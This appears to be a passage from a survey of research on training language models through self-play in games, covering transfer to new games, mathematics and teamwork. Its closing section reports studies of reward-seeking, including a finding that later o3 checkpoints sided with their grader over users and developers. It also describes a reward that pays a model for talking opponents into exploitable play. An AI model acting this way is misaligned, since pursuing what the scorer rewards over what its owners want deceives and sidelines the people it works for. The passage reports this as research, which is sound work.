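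Part of what the model learned from SPIRAL training was probably how to give legal moves. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5 percent of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5 percent of Kuhn poker games, while a program that picked moves at random won 24.5 and 31.3 percent. A model that does worse than random play probably often fails to give a legal move. Over six games, the three used in training and three new ones, the model trained on all three averaged 59.5 percent against Gemini, up from 18.7. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, with no SPIRAL training, averaged 57.6 percent.

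People are a harder test than another fixed model because they can adapt, though someone who plays a few games has little time to learn a model's habits. After self-play, the negotiators that Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than before with people, and at least 14 times higher with themselves. Some of the skill therefore carried over to human partners, but much of it did not.

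### Training on a credulous opponent

In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in three games where the players talk before they act. Its opponent was a frozen, untrained copy of itself, so this was not self-play. Only the untrained copy faced an opponent optimised against it.

The trained player's win rate in rock-paper-scissors rose from 31 to 73 percent. In bargaining over the size and price of an order, its share of the surplus rose from 38 to 82 percent. In a third game, where two sellers set prices and the one with the lower price takes the whole market, the trained player learned to argue for high prices and then undercut the other seller.

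Part of the reward explains these tactics. At each point in the conversation, the researchers estimated how likely the opponent was to make each move, then calculated the most any policy could earn against those probabilities. They added this amount to the trained player's reward. In a zero-sum game, it equals the value of the game plus the opponent's exploitability, so it rewarded the model for talking its opponent into becoming more exploitable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the trained player could not use paper, the bonus raised its win rate from 42 to 56 percent. When the researchers instead rewarded accurate predictions of the opponent, the win rate was only 21 percent.

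A player that wins this way can be very easy to beat. The best rock-paper-scissors players hinted at one move and made another. If such a player hints at rock, expects paper in reply and throws scissors, an opponent who has learned the trick throws rock and wins every round. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only against a fixed language model, not people.

Testing the finished player against a newly trained opponent need not take much compute. Piche and colleagues trained each of their attackers for about 12 hours on one GPU. A SPIRAL run on the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. Adding a 12-hour attack would increase that by about 6 percent. The attack would be far smaller than the one that defeated KataGo, but it would be a harder test than a match against Gemini.

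### From small games to larger ones

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill learned in self-play carries over to new games. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another hints. The new games were Connect Four, Leduc poker and a bigger version of Hanabi, each a larger counterpart of one of the training games.

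The model played against tree-search programs in the board games, against equilibrium or near-equilibrium players in poker, and with itself in Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues score results on a scale where 100 is the theoretical best and 0 is the worst they observed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way rose from 7 to 54 in Leduc poker, from 5 to 37 in the larger version of Hanabi, and from 10 to 22 in Connect Four.

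These are real gains in games the model had not practised, but they don't show that it is safe from exploitation. The best possible result against an equilibrium player is the value of the game, so a score of 54 means the model still makes outright mistakes. Even a model that scored 100 might have habits that another opponent could exploit.

Yuan and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The table averages each 4-billion-parameter model's scores over moving first and second.

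| Trained on | Training opponent | Score in that game | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Bigger Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Itself | 53.7 | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Tree search | 65.0 | 13.0 | 41.5 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn poker | Itself | 50.8 | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker | Equilibrium player | 45.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against tree search produced the best tic-tac-toe player, as expected, since the same program was one of the two test opponents. That model did much worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. The model trained against the equilibrium poker player scored zero in every other game, which looks more like a failure to produce valid moves than poor strategy. An equilibrium opponent also gives a weak training signal, because every move in the equilibrium mix earns the same reward against it.

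The other evidence on new games is more limited. Zhang, Rong and colleagues tested their model on three new games, but only against opponents that played at random. Its average win rate rose from 65 to 73 percent, and almost all of the increase came from the prisoner's dilemma, where it rose from 37 to 60 percent. A player who defects in that game never scores less than the other player. If a win meant outscoring the opponent, the model may simply have defected more often, as Piche and colleagues' models learned to do in self-play.

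### Learning with an eye on the other player's learning

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used two word games in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature of an object at a time until a listener can pick the object out from a list. In Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess the word first.

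The models began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dialogues written by stronger models, then learned from recorded games against themselves. The new method, FoPO, adds a term to the usual reinforcement-learning update. This term estimates how a change in one player's policy would alter the other player's next update, and how that would in turn affect the first player's reward. LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method, uses the same idea, and FoPO approximates it in a way that is practical to compute for language models.

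In games of Taboo using secret words set aside for testing, models trained with FoPO won more often than models trained with other methods. This was again cross-play between separately trained models, none of which had trained specifically to beat the FoPO model.

The researchers then tested the models on seven unfamiliar multi-player games from the γ-Bench collection. The table gives the average score of models trained on both word games. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, used here for ordinary self-play.

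| Model | Original | After SFT | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then FoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

The paper reports an average of 51.5 for the original Qwen3-14B, but the model's scores on the seven games average 57.7, so its total gain from training is 6.6 points, not 12.8. Supervised fine-tuning alone supplied about half of that gain, and about two-thirds of Llama's. Ordinary self-play then added about a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama. The improvement in the new games therefore came largely from imitating stronger models, with a smaller contribution from the foresight term.

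The average also doesn't show that Llama's score in the auction fell from 28.9 to 13.3 after the full training. The auction is the γ-Bench game closest to the bidding discussed in earlier sections.

### Mathematics and teamwork

SPIRAL attracted attention mainly for its results outside games. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the models on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, none of which appeared in training. For comparison, they trained other copies by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

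| Model | Original | SFT on winning games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and simple negotiation raised mathematics scores by a surprisingly large amount, but only in the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may mostly have taught the base models to use reasoning they were already capable of, which ordinary post-training also does.

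To explain the gains, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in game transcripts and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions, which is consistent with models using the habit where it fits.

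MARSHAL's models also did better when several copies worked on a problem together. Their average over seven benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 76.0 percent in a system where agents debate the answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 percent in one where they collaborate. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 10 points on a mathematics competition, or three more problems out of 30. In the debates, failures such as ignoring the other agent or drifting off the task became less common. Both systems test teamwork, since no agent in them benefits from misleading the model.

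Better reasoning might make a model less exploitable, for instance by helping it notice that an offer is below cost, but it doesn't do so reliably. GPT-6 Astra reasons far better than any model in these studies, yet it seldom randomised when it should have in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games.

### Variety in training, and what it favours

Training on several games helped in most of these studies, though less than one might expect. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 percent on SPIRAL's reasoning benchmarks after training on Kuhn poker alone and 44.5 percent after training on all three games. SFT on either word game alone raised Qwen3-14B's γ-Bench score by less than a point, while SFT on both raised it by about three points.

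In MARSHAL, training on a game similar to the test game helped more than training on a larger number of games. The model trained on all three games scored 54.6 in Leduc poker, below the 63.0 of the model trained only on Kuhn poker. Hua and colleagues likewise found that bargaining skill carried over mainly between games of the same type. But removing Hanabi from the three training games lowered the Leduc score to 30.0, which is hard to explain by similarity between games. Yuan and colleagues report a single score for each variant, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

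The case for varied opponents is less well tested. SPIRAL, MARSHAL and SCO-PAL all found that self-play beat training against one fixed opponent at a time, but none compared it with training against the kind of mixed population that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues recommend. When Zhang, Rong and colleagues trained their model against its own earlier versions, it improved for two rounds and got slightly worse in the third.

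Reasoning before each move also seems to matter, because a model that learns to play one game without reasoning has little to carry over to the next. Without the separate averages for each role, SPIRAL's models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only their moves, and their mathematics scores fell from 35 to 12 percent.

Training on varied games can also favour unwanted strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a model divides its practice equally among ten games. Training reinforces the habit of opening in the centre only during tic-tac-toe, a tenth of the time, but can reinforce thinking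 through the opponent's replies in all ten games. However, working out what the scoring program rewards, and doing that, also earns reward in all ten.

The last of these habits is called reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post that explores it with a toy model, similarly concludes that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be.

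Evidence from real models is mixed. In an experiment published in July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

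In tic-tac-toe or poker, reward-seeking would be hard to distinguish from good play, because the rules decide who wins. The two lead to different behavior when the score leaves out something the model's owner cares about, such as honesty in a negotiation, or when another model assigns the score, as in Self-RedTeam.
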